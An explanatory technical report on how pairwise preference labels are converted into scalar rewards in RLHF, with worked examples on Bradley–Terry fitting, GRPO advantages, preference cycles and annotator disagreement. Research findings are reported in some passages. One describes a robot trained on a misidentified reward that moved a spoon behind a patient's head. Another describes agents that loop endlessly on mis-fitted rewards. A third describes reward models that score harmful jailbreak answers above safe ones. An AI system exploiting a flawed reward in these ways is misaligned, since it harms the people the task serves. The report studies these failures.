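# Turning pairwise preferences into scalar rewards: approximation errors and training stability

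## How comparisons become rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, an image model or a robot controller on judgments of its outputs. The model being trained, called the policy, samples answers to a prompt. A judge evaluates them, and a learning algorithm makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. Developers use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as the usefulness of advice or the tone of a letter.

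A human or machine judge usually compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The learning algorithm needs a reward, which is a single number for each answer. Any procedure that turns comparisons into rewards is a conversion. Several conversions are in use, and they produce different numbers. Researchers disagree on whether this step harms training.

### Why comparisons, and why numbers

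Comparisons are preferred to absolute scores because people find it much easier to give them consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and Atari players on human choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors needed only three to five seconds per choice. The team also tested which kind of label worked better for learning, using a synthetic judge that could supply either from the task's true reward. On the robot tasks, a reward network that learned to predict comparisons worked much better than one that learned to predict scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On Atari, neither had a consistent lead. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites supporting survey research by McCarty and Shrum (2000), in which forced-choice rankings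 separated people's preferences more sharply than rating scales did, with fewer extreme scores.

The need for a number comes from the update rule. In policy-gradient methods, the family to which the usual RLHF algorithms belong, the change to the policy's parameters θ has the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that increases the probability of the sampled output a in context s, and that Ψ is a single number that multiplies this gradient. A positive Ψ raises the output's probability, a negative Ψ lowers it, and the size of Ψ sets the size of the step. To use a comparison such as "B beats C" in this formula, we first have to convert it into a number for B and a number for C.

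A policy in training also produces far more output than people can judge. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions and used a learned reward function for the rest.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most learned reward functions rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

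$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" gets three answers. Answer A gives six minutes and adds that cold water stops the cooking. Answer B gives only the six minutes. Answer C gives twelve, which is wrong. Of 100 people, 73 prefer A to B, 88 prefer B to C, and 95 prefer A to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other, so A scores about 1 above B (ln(73/27)), B about 2 above C, and A about 3 above C. The scores 3, 2 and 0 fit all of these votes because the gaps add up, which is not always the case.

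Preference data rarely hold a hundred votes on one pair. Developers instead train a neural network with parameters φ on many single verdicts, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_+) - r_\phi(x,y_-)\big)\big]$$

If the network scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 2, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler prefers A and 1.31 when the labeler prefers B, so an unexpected preference changes the scores more in training than an expected one. The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of them, called a prompt offset, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A and B could equally well score 13 and 12. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, partly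 because the comparisons did not determine the rewards' absolute level.

One ranking can supply many comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and training on them as independent examples makes the reward model overfit. Averaging the loss over all pairs from one prompt within a single training batch addresses this.

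### Three kinds of judge

A network trained on comparisons in this way is a scalar reward model. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that maps its last internal state to one number. Training requires two answers per prompt, but the model scores each answer separately, so after training it can score a single answer.

A pairwise judge is a generative model that takes two answers together and outputs a verdict on which is better, often after writing out its reasoning. Developers can prompt a general language model to do this, or train one to predict the label people chose. The judge cannot grade a single answer. Its verdict may also depend on which answer comes first, so careful users query both orders. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) add a penalty during the judge's training for verdicts that change when the answers are swapped.

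A pointwise judge is also a generative model, but it reads one answer and writes a score for it, often against a list of criteria. It is usually trained on absolute ratings, which *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes as costly and prone to noise.

| Judge | Reads in training | Reads in use | Calls to rank N answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Two answers, scored separately, and the verdict between them | One answer | N |
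| Pairwise judge | Two answers together and the verdict between them | Two answers together | N(N − 1)/2 for all pairs |
| Pointwise judge | Usually one answer and its rating | One answer | N |

The last column matters because policy training repeats the ranking for every prompt. Comparing all pairs takes 28 calls for 8 answers, 120 for 16, and 2,016 for 64. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. Each call to a generative judge that reasons in text also takes much longer than one pass through a scalar model.

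There are two ways to reduce the number of judge calls. If the judge's verdicts never contradict each other, a sorting procedure can rank N answers in roughly N log₂ N calls, or 64 for a group of 16. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a figure of this order for their method of counting wins, but they also describe the number of calls as quadratic, and their formula as written runs over every pair. They also suggest comparing each of the m sampled answers with n fixed "anchor" answers, which takes m × n calls. This takes fewer calls than comparing every pair only if there are fewer than (m − 1)/2 anchors. With 16 samples, comparing every pair takes 120 calls, while 4 anchors take 64 and 8 anchors take 128. Repeating each query to get a majority vote multiplies the number of calls, so eight votes per pair for all pairs of 16 answers takes 960 calls for one prompt.

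### From a reward to an update

Algorithms usually use the advantage rather than the raw reward as the multiplier Ψ. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which estimates the reward the policy usually gets on the prompt. An update makes an answer with reward 0.8 more likely if the baseline is 0.5, and less likely if it is 0.9. As long as the baseline does not depend on the particular answer, subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

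Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, takes its baseline from a value model. This is a second network, about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward still to come at each token (a word or word fragment). PPO also restricts how far one batch of data can move the policy. Write ρ for the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and A for its advantage. PPO then maximises the average of

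$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token with positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, it stops contributing to the update; the same holds for a token with negative advantage whose ratio has fallen below 1 − ε. RLHF recipes usually add a further penalty, the KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as.

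Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. A value model takes up a great deal of memory, and it is hard to train well when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt instead, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath's own runs, and computes the advantage of answer i from the group's rewards:

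$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of the answer receives this same advantage. The subtraction cancels any offset shared by all answers to a prompt, and the division cancels any common scale, so rewards of 3, 2 and 0 have exactly the same effect as 30, 20 and 0. *DeepSeekMath* presents the method as a natural fit for reward models, which also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. The normalisation preserves only the relative spacing of the rewards within the group, and the conversions produce different spacings.

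### One prompt, three conversions

The oldest conversion uses the fitted latent score directly as the reward. In the egg example, a scalar reward model scores answers A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0. GRPO then subtracts the mean of 1.67 and divides by the standard deviation of 1.25, which gives advantages of 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34.

Another conversion brings in a reference answer, a fixed answer to the same prompt, and rewards each sample with its probability of beating it. Xu and colleagues have a pairwise judge read the sampled answer y and the reference y* in both orders and average the two probabilities:

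$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(y \succ y^* \mid y \text{ first}) + P(y \succ y^* \mid y^* \text{ first})\big]$$

An answer identical to the reference then earns exactly 0.5. A scalar reward model can also give this probability, as σ(r(y) − r(y*)). Suppose the reference for the egg is "between five and ten minutes" and would score 1 on the scale above. Answer A beats it with probability 0.88, B with 0.73 and C with 0.27, and their advantages become 0.97, 0.40 and −1.37.

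Developers choose the reference. Xu and colleagues use the ground-truth answer in their data, while the common recipe that Wang and colleagues describe uses the current policy's most probable answer. The reward can also be coarser. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), the report on a small language model, describes a stage of pointwise reinforcement learning followed by a pairwise stage in which an answer earns 1 for beating the reference and 0 for losing to it. Under that rule, A and B would most likely both earn 1, and the policy would learn nothing about the difference between them.

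In the remaining conversion, the judge compares the sampled answers only with each other, and each answer's reward is its win rate within the group. Wang and colleagues write this reward as the number of wins times a scaling factor, which gives the same advantages under GRPO because the normalisation removes the factor. If the judge always picks the answer the majority prefers, A wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C wins none. The rewards are then 1, 0.5 and 0, and the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Comparing each answer with several anchors falls between this conversion and the previous one, because it counts wins, but against answers from outside the group.

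| Conversion | Reward for A, B, C | GRPO advantage for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted latent score | 3, 2, 0 | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 |
| Probability of beating the reference answer | 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 | 0.97, 0.40, −1.37 |
| Win rate within the group | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

All three conversions rank the answers in the same order, but they differ mostly in how they treat B, the correct but bare answer. The fitted score encourages B slightly, and the reference comparison encourages it somewhat more because both correct answers beat a middling reference. The win rate neither encourages nor discourages B, because it counts a narrow 73-to-27 loss and a clear 88-to-12 win as one comparison each, so they cancel out.

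### The claim and the four views

Whether such differences matter for training is disputed. This report examines the claim by Jian and colleagues that conversion "introduces approximation errors and makes training less stable than pointwise methods". Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a reward may misstate how much better answer A is than answer B and still push every answer in the right direction at a steady pace.

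Researchers also criticize different conversions. Jian and colleagues criticize the conversion of pairwise judges' verdicts into absolute rewards. Xu and colleagues criticize the fitted Bradley–Terry score, which they say often lacks calibration, meaning that the same size of reward can mean different things for different prompts and the learning algorithm may respond to it incorrectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an older and more general form of the concern. The reward function learns to predict comparisons but is then used to train an agent, and this mismatch may lead to worse policies.

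There are four current views on how to use comparisons in training. The most conservative is that one fitted score per answer is enough, provided that developers centre and rescale it before using it to train the policy. Xu and colleagues would instead keep the comparison during policy training, so that the policy maximises its chance of beating another answer. Wang and colleagues have the judge compare the sampled answers and reward the wins, so it doesn't need to produce a meaningful score. Jian and colleagues use comparisons only to train the judge, which then scores each of the policy's answers separately.

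## What a fitted score can get wrong

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes two approximations that standard RLHF depends on. The first is that a score for each answer can replace preferences between pairs of answers. The second is that a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons will also score the policy's new answers correctly.

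A reward model can predict preferences very well and still misjudge new answers. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 synthetic comparisons each. On unseen comparisons of the same kind, the models picked the better behaviour 93 to 98% of the time. But a robot trained on the learned reward for scratching an itch succeeded in 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for a robot trained on the true reward. In the training data for a feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. As a result, it gave a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient. A pairwise judge trained on the same data could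 learn the same false cue, so this failure isn't a reason to avoid scalar rewards in particular.

Replacing comparisons with scores introduces errors. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single score, that preferences are never circular, and that it doesn't matter who judges. Real preferences often violate these assumptions, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

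Some violations change the order of the answers, and others change only the spacing of their scores, which can matter as much. In the egg example, the scores 3, 2 and 0 gave the correct but bare answer B an advantage of 0.27 under GRPO. If A's score rises to 10 and the others stay the same, the order doesn't change, but B's advantage falls to −0.46, so training makes this correct answer less likely.

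### Cycles

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 80 to 20. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The scores that come out of the fit depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data the Bradley–Terry fit minimises

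$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} w_{yy'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(y \succ y')\;\Big\|\;\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big)$$

Here P is the true preference probability, w is the share of comparisons that involve the pair, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. The fit therefore matches frequently compared pairs most closely, even when this makes it less accurate on the others.

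If each of three answers beats one rival 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common, each answer wins half of its comparisons. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The policy then learns nothing from these answers, although people have a clear preference on each pair.

If the data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons, the fitted reward gap for each pair is ln(80/20) = 1.39. A then scores 2.77 above C, and the model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, although the true rate is 20%. If the data also include A–C comparisons, a quarter as many as for each other pair, the prediction is 78%. The fitted gap between A and C therefore depends on which pairs the developers collected and how often.

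More labels on A–B and B–C only reduce the uncertainty in the 94% estimate. Labels on A–C expose the mistake but cannot remove the misfit, because no set of scores fits a cycle. People's preferences here contain no overall order, so any order in the scores comes from how the pairs were sampled.

Scores can misfit preferences even without a cycle. If only 88% of people in the egg example had preferred A to C, instead of 95%, the score gaps would no longer add up. The fit would then miss all three percentages but still rank the answers correctly. Pukdee and colleagues measured how such errors change with more data in a synthetic test with 16 items. When Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce the preferences, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the team altered the preferences so that no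 scores could reproduce them, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The fitted scores approached the same values in both cases, so a developer who checked only whether the scores had settled would not notice the problem.

Under their theory, the Bradley–Terry model holds if the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. Developers who produce the preferred answer by editing the rejected one break this condition, so their data may not fit the model.

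Cycles can arise even if every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 67% prefer C to A. Consistent annotators can't produce a cycle with 80% majorities, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the majorities average at most 67%. In an 80% cycle, some annotators must contradict themselves, perhaps because they judge each pair on a different quality.

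### Annotators who disagree

Preference datasets usually pool labels from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't identify who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that, with hidden context, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

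Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, derive the result in a few lines. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's score is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

where z is a randomly drawn rival. The right side is y's actual average win rate, or Borda count, and the left side is the win rate that the scores predict. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

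Averaging an answer's win rate over the other answers can reverse a majority's preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. Answer B loses to A but beats C with every annotator, so its average is 70%. The fitted score for B is about 0.3 above the score for A, which implies 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would score 0.4 above B.

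Answer C might be just a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies especially relevant to language models, because a model samples the same answer in many wordings. The number of wordings in the data then affects the reward, regardless of what people think of the content. Developers often reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting. This changes the ranking method to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, and A comes first again. But a 51% majority and a 99% majority then produce the same label.

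Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning it gives users an average benefit of 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons favour the response that leaves it out, so the reward model learns to penalise mentioning it.

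More comparison data does not solve this problem in general. The same team proves that any method that learns only from such comparisons will, in some cases, rank answers differently from their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. They can disagree even when the majority favours the more beneficial answer in every pair.

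Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants. Borda count gives less weight to extreme benefits and harms than an average does. That hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme preferences. The team considers that influence a possible danger of averaging.

Mixed instructions have the same effect as mixed annotators, and there is evidence of this from language models. Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on ordinary questions and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

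| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scores the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks, because its single score has to trade off helpfulness against harm and the labels don't show which of the two they refer to. To address this, the team uses a model that gives each answer a distribution of possible scores. When one version of this model ranked answers by a very low point of their distributions, the harmful answer came first in 13.4% of jailbreaks, and accuracy on ordinary questions was 66.2%. These figures describe the reward models, not policies trained on them.

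*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a similar model that spreads probability over a fixed list of ratings. If annotators are split, the distribution can have two peaks, one for each camp, which a single Bradley–Terry score cannot represent. Policy training still needs one number per answer, so the developer has to choose deliberately how to reduce the distribution to a number, such as by using its average or its low end.

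### One label per pair

In many datasets, each pair of answers has only one label, which is not enough to distinguish a preference that 80% of people share from one that everybody shares. For that pair, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores grows. The loss is 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. If nothing else in the data constrains the two scores, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

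An infinite gap defeats the KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain this with the policy that best balances the reward against a penalty of strength τ. For two answers A and B, this policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\tau}\right)$$

where π_ref is the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives both answers the same probability and τ is 1. With the gap of 1.39 that matches an 80% preference, the trained policy produces A four times as often as B. With a gap of 10, it produces A about 22,000 times as often. Raising τ to 5 brings that ratio down to about 7, but no finite τ can offset an infinite gap: the policy simply stops producing B.

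A bounded reward avoids this. If the reward is the probability of beating some other answer, the gap between two rewards can never exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

In practice, the gaps between a reward model's scores stay far from infinite because the network shares its parameters across all prompts, developers train it for a limited time, and they often penalise large weights or scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the policy close to its starting point. They mainly criticise direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and so loses this protection. Their argument counts against the Bradley–Terry assumption in general, but it also gives a reason to keep the scalar reward model.

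Label smoothing is a more deliberate way to limit the gap. Instead of treating the label as certain, the developer assumes a small chance ε that it is wrong. For a gap Δ between the preferred and the rejected answer, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The second term grows with the gap, so the loss now has a minimum at Δ = ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. The KL penalty is then weighed against a finite gap. However, the limit is the same for every pair with one label, whether the underlying preference is narrow or unanimous. Smoothing also distorts pairs with many labels. With ε = 0.1, it moves the target for an 80% preference to 74% and shrinks the gap from 1.39 to 1.05.

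More data corrects this error if it includes repeated labels on the same pair or on very similar pairs. If 80% of people prefer A, five labels are unanimous for A about a third of the time, and twenty labels only about 1% of the time. Collecting more pairs with one label each helps only as far as the network generalises between them. The error mostly affects the spacing between scores, but it can also affect their order if a pair's only label comes from the minority and the network memorises it. With an 80% preference, one in five pairs gets a minority label.

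### The logistic link

Even with perfect data, the scores magnify small differences between near-certain preferences. An answer that beats a rival 99% of the time scores 4.6 above it, and one that wins 99.9% of the time scores 6.9 above it. Raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds 2.3 to the score, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. A policy that maximises the score gains equally from either improvement, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider potentially undesirable.

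The fault is in the link function, the curve that turns score differences into probabilities. The logistic curve follows from a particular assumption about the noise in people's judgments. Assuming normally distributed noise instead gives the older Thurstone–Mosteller model, which spaces the scores differently for the same votes. In that model, the score gap for a 99.9% win probability is 33% larger than the gap for 99%, compared with 50% larger on the logistic scale. Votes on a single pair are not enough to determine which curve is right, because either curve can match any percentage. The win probability is not a neutral measure of quality either, because it cannot rise above 100% to reflect further improvement in an answer that already always wins.

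More data makes the estimated gap more precise but does not remove the stretching. Enough data is also hard to collect when win rates are near 100%, because a 99% win rate produces about ten losses per thousand comparisons and a 99.9% win rate produces about one. With 100 labels and a true win rate of 99%, there is a 37% chance that the favourite wins every comparison, which makes the estimated gap infinite.

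When answers to one prompt face the same rival, the link function changes the spacing of their scores but not their order, because a higher win probability always means a higher score. The order of policies can change once training averages over prompts. Suppose one policy beats the reference answer 99.9% of the time on one prompt and 40% on another, while a second policy beats it 90% and 75% of the time. The first policy has a higher average score above the reference (3.3 against 1.6) but a lower average win rate (70% against 82.5%). A developer who fits latent scores and one who rewards the probability of winning would therefore favour different policies, even if both had the same perfectly accurate preference data.

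### Advantage mistaken for reward

In robotics and games, people usually compare segments, short stretches of behaviour from the middle of a task. The standard fit assumes that people prefer the segment that collects more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if they judge segments by the quality of the decisions instead.

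In a task where an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, a segment with two steps towards the goal and a segment with two steps away from it both collect −2. The standard model therefore predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the first segment. They can see that the agent in the second has wasted four steps, the two it took the wrong way and the two it will need to come back. In an earlier study, the same research group found that a model based on this kind of waste predicted human labels better than one based on collected reward.

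The fitted number for each action then estimates its optimal advantage, written

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here Q* is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards, and V* is the total from acting perfectly throughout. The best action in a state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative optimal advantage. PPO and GRPO use a different advantage, whose baseline is what the current policy usually earns rather than what a perfect policy would earn.

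Using exact optimal advantages as rewards does no harm. The highest possible total reward is 0, and an agent reaches it only by choosing a best action in every state, which is also optimal under the true reward. Learning may be faster, since each reward already reflects the long-term consequences of an action. In simulated grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with these rewards than with the true ones.

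Fitted values are less safe, because a constant added to every step cannot be determined from preferences between segments of equal length. If the constant is large enough that some loop of actions earns a positive total, the agent does best by repeating that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does best by ending the task, even when it should carry on. The team compared this misuse, in which the agent maximises the total of the fitted values, with taking the action with the highest value in each state. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. All the preferences were synthetic and followed the decision-quality model, so the runs show how the mistake affects performance if people do judge this way.

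More comparisons of the same kind never determine the constant. Including segments that continue past the end of the task with no further reward helps, because they give the fit a zero point. With more of this data, the best fitted value in each state moved closer to 0 but did not reach it. The constant can reverse the order of two complete attempts of different lengths, though it does not change the order of actions within a state.

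Language-model training mostly avoids the problem because it usually treats a whole answer as one action and gives the reward once. The unknown constant then adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt. Knox and colleagues point out that the training computation is the same whether the score is a reward or an optimal advantage. The distinction would matter if developers trained a chatbot on the sum of its scores over a long conversation, since a positive constant would reward it for prolonging the exchange and a negative one for cutting it short.

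## First view: one fitted score is enough once it is centred and rescaled

A scalar reward model takes little compute to use, needing only one quick pass per answer, and it has a long record of working. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO and a Bradley–Terry reward model to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on example summaries.

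The theoretical argument for this view is that policy training doesn't depend on most of what a fitted score gets wrong. Improving the answers to a prompt requires knowing which ones are better. The absolute level of the scores doesn't matter for this, and getting the size of the gap between two answers' scores wrong does less damage than ranking the answers in the wrong order.

### Why the right order may be enough

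Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) develop this argument in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. They begin with an apparent problem in applying the Bradley–Terry model to reward modelling. The model works well for players who meet often, such as the 130 language models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which had played more than 26,000 matches each on average. In reward modelling, every answer is a player, and it usually plays once. Estimating separate scores for N answers takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a typical preference dataset has only N/2.

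A neural network gets round this by sharing information between answers. It computes each score from an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and the answer, so one comparison also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons n grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound falls as

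$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}$$

where β measures how smooth the reward is and α is a second regularity constant. If d is ten times (1 + α)β, then ten times as much data lowers the bound by only 19%. Language-model embeddings typically have thousands of dimensions, so the theorem shows that the fit converges but not that it converges quickly.

The same error in a preference probability p also causes a larger error in the score gap when the preference is strong. Converting it to a gap error means dividing by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 for a 99% preference. The gap error is then about 25 times as large for the 99% preference as for the evenly matched pair.

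Such errors are harmless if only the order counts. Sun and colleagues call a learned reward r̂ order-consistent with the true reward r if, for any two prompt–answer pairs,

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

Picking the best of several answers with an order-consistent reward gives the same result as picking with the true reward, however distorted the gaps between scores are.

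They also prove that a reward model that matches nearly all of the annotators' labels gets most of the true order right. But to guarantee the right order on about 75% of pairs, the model must match at least 99.6% of the labels, and annotators must be right at least about 97% of the time on nearly every pair. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, so the practical case for this view rests on experiments.

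If the goal is to rank answers, the Bradley–Terry loss is only one option. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two examples, the preferred answer labelled "won" and the rejected answer labelled "lost". Any standard classifier can learn to predict the label from a single answer, and its predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward.

With unlimited and evenly sampled comparisons, the classifier's predicted probability for an answer is its average win rate against the other answers to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry fit also ranks answers by this average, known as the Borda count, so both methods can reverse a majority's preference. The classifier does remove the prompt offset. Each comparison within a prompt adds one win and one loss, so the predicted win rates for that prompt must average 50%.

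The team compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two sets of prompts from Anthropic. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. To imitate human mistakes, they made wrong labels more likely when two answers had similar scores, which produced error rates from 5% to 38%. They used each learned reward to choose the best of 500 answers to every test prompt, then scored the chosen answer with the annotator model. The classifiers generally led to better choices, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated mistakes followed the logistic curve, so the Bradley–Terry assumption was true in these tests, and neither cycles nor a wrong link function can explain the Bradley–Terry models' weaker results.

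Comparing answers to different prompts improved the picks further. It helped most when the two answers to a single prompt were similar in quality, because the reward model learned little from comparing those. It might work less well with human labels, because people may struggle to say whether an answer about eggs is better than an answer about taxes, while a reward model can put both on one scale.

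Picking the best of 500 answers depends only on the order of their scores, so the experiments do not show whether distorted gaps between scores harm policy training. The team chose this test because training a policy in every set-up would have taken too many resources.

There are reasons to think they can. An answer's reward minus the group mean equals its average gap to all the answers in the group:

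$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_i - r_j)$$

If the order is right, every gap in this sum has the right sign. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, concludes that a distorted gap can rescale a pair's contribution to the update but cannot reverse it. The sum of the contributions can still change sign. In the egg example, answer B's sum changed sign when A's score rose to 10, because B's gap of −8 to A outweighed its gap of +2 to C. With only two answers in the group, the right order is enough to push both in the right direction.

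### What a prompt offset does

Comparisons within a prompt leave its offset undetermined. Suppose the fitted reward is r(x, y) + b(x), where b depends only on the prompt. The average policy-gradient update for this prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r+b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + b(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

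The last expectation is zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The offset therefore leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates much noisier. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, which earn 5.0 and 5.2 and which the policy produces equally often. Let θ be the log-odds of producing the better one. Sampling the better answer changes θ in proportion to 5.2 × 0.5 = 2.6, and sampling the worse answer changes it in proportion to 5.0 × (−0.5) = −2.5. The average is +0.05, which correctly favours the better answer, but each single update is about 50 times as large. It takes about 2,600 samples for the standard error of their average to fall to 0.05. If the rewards were centred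 to −0.1 and 0.1, every sample would contribute exactly +0.05.

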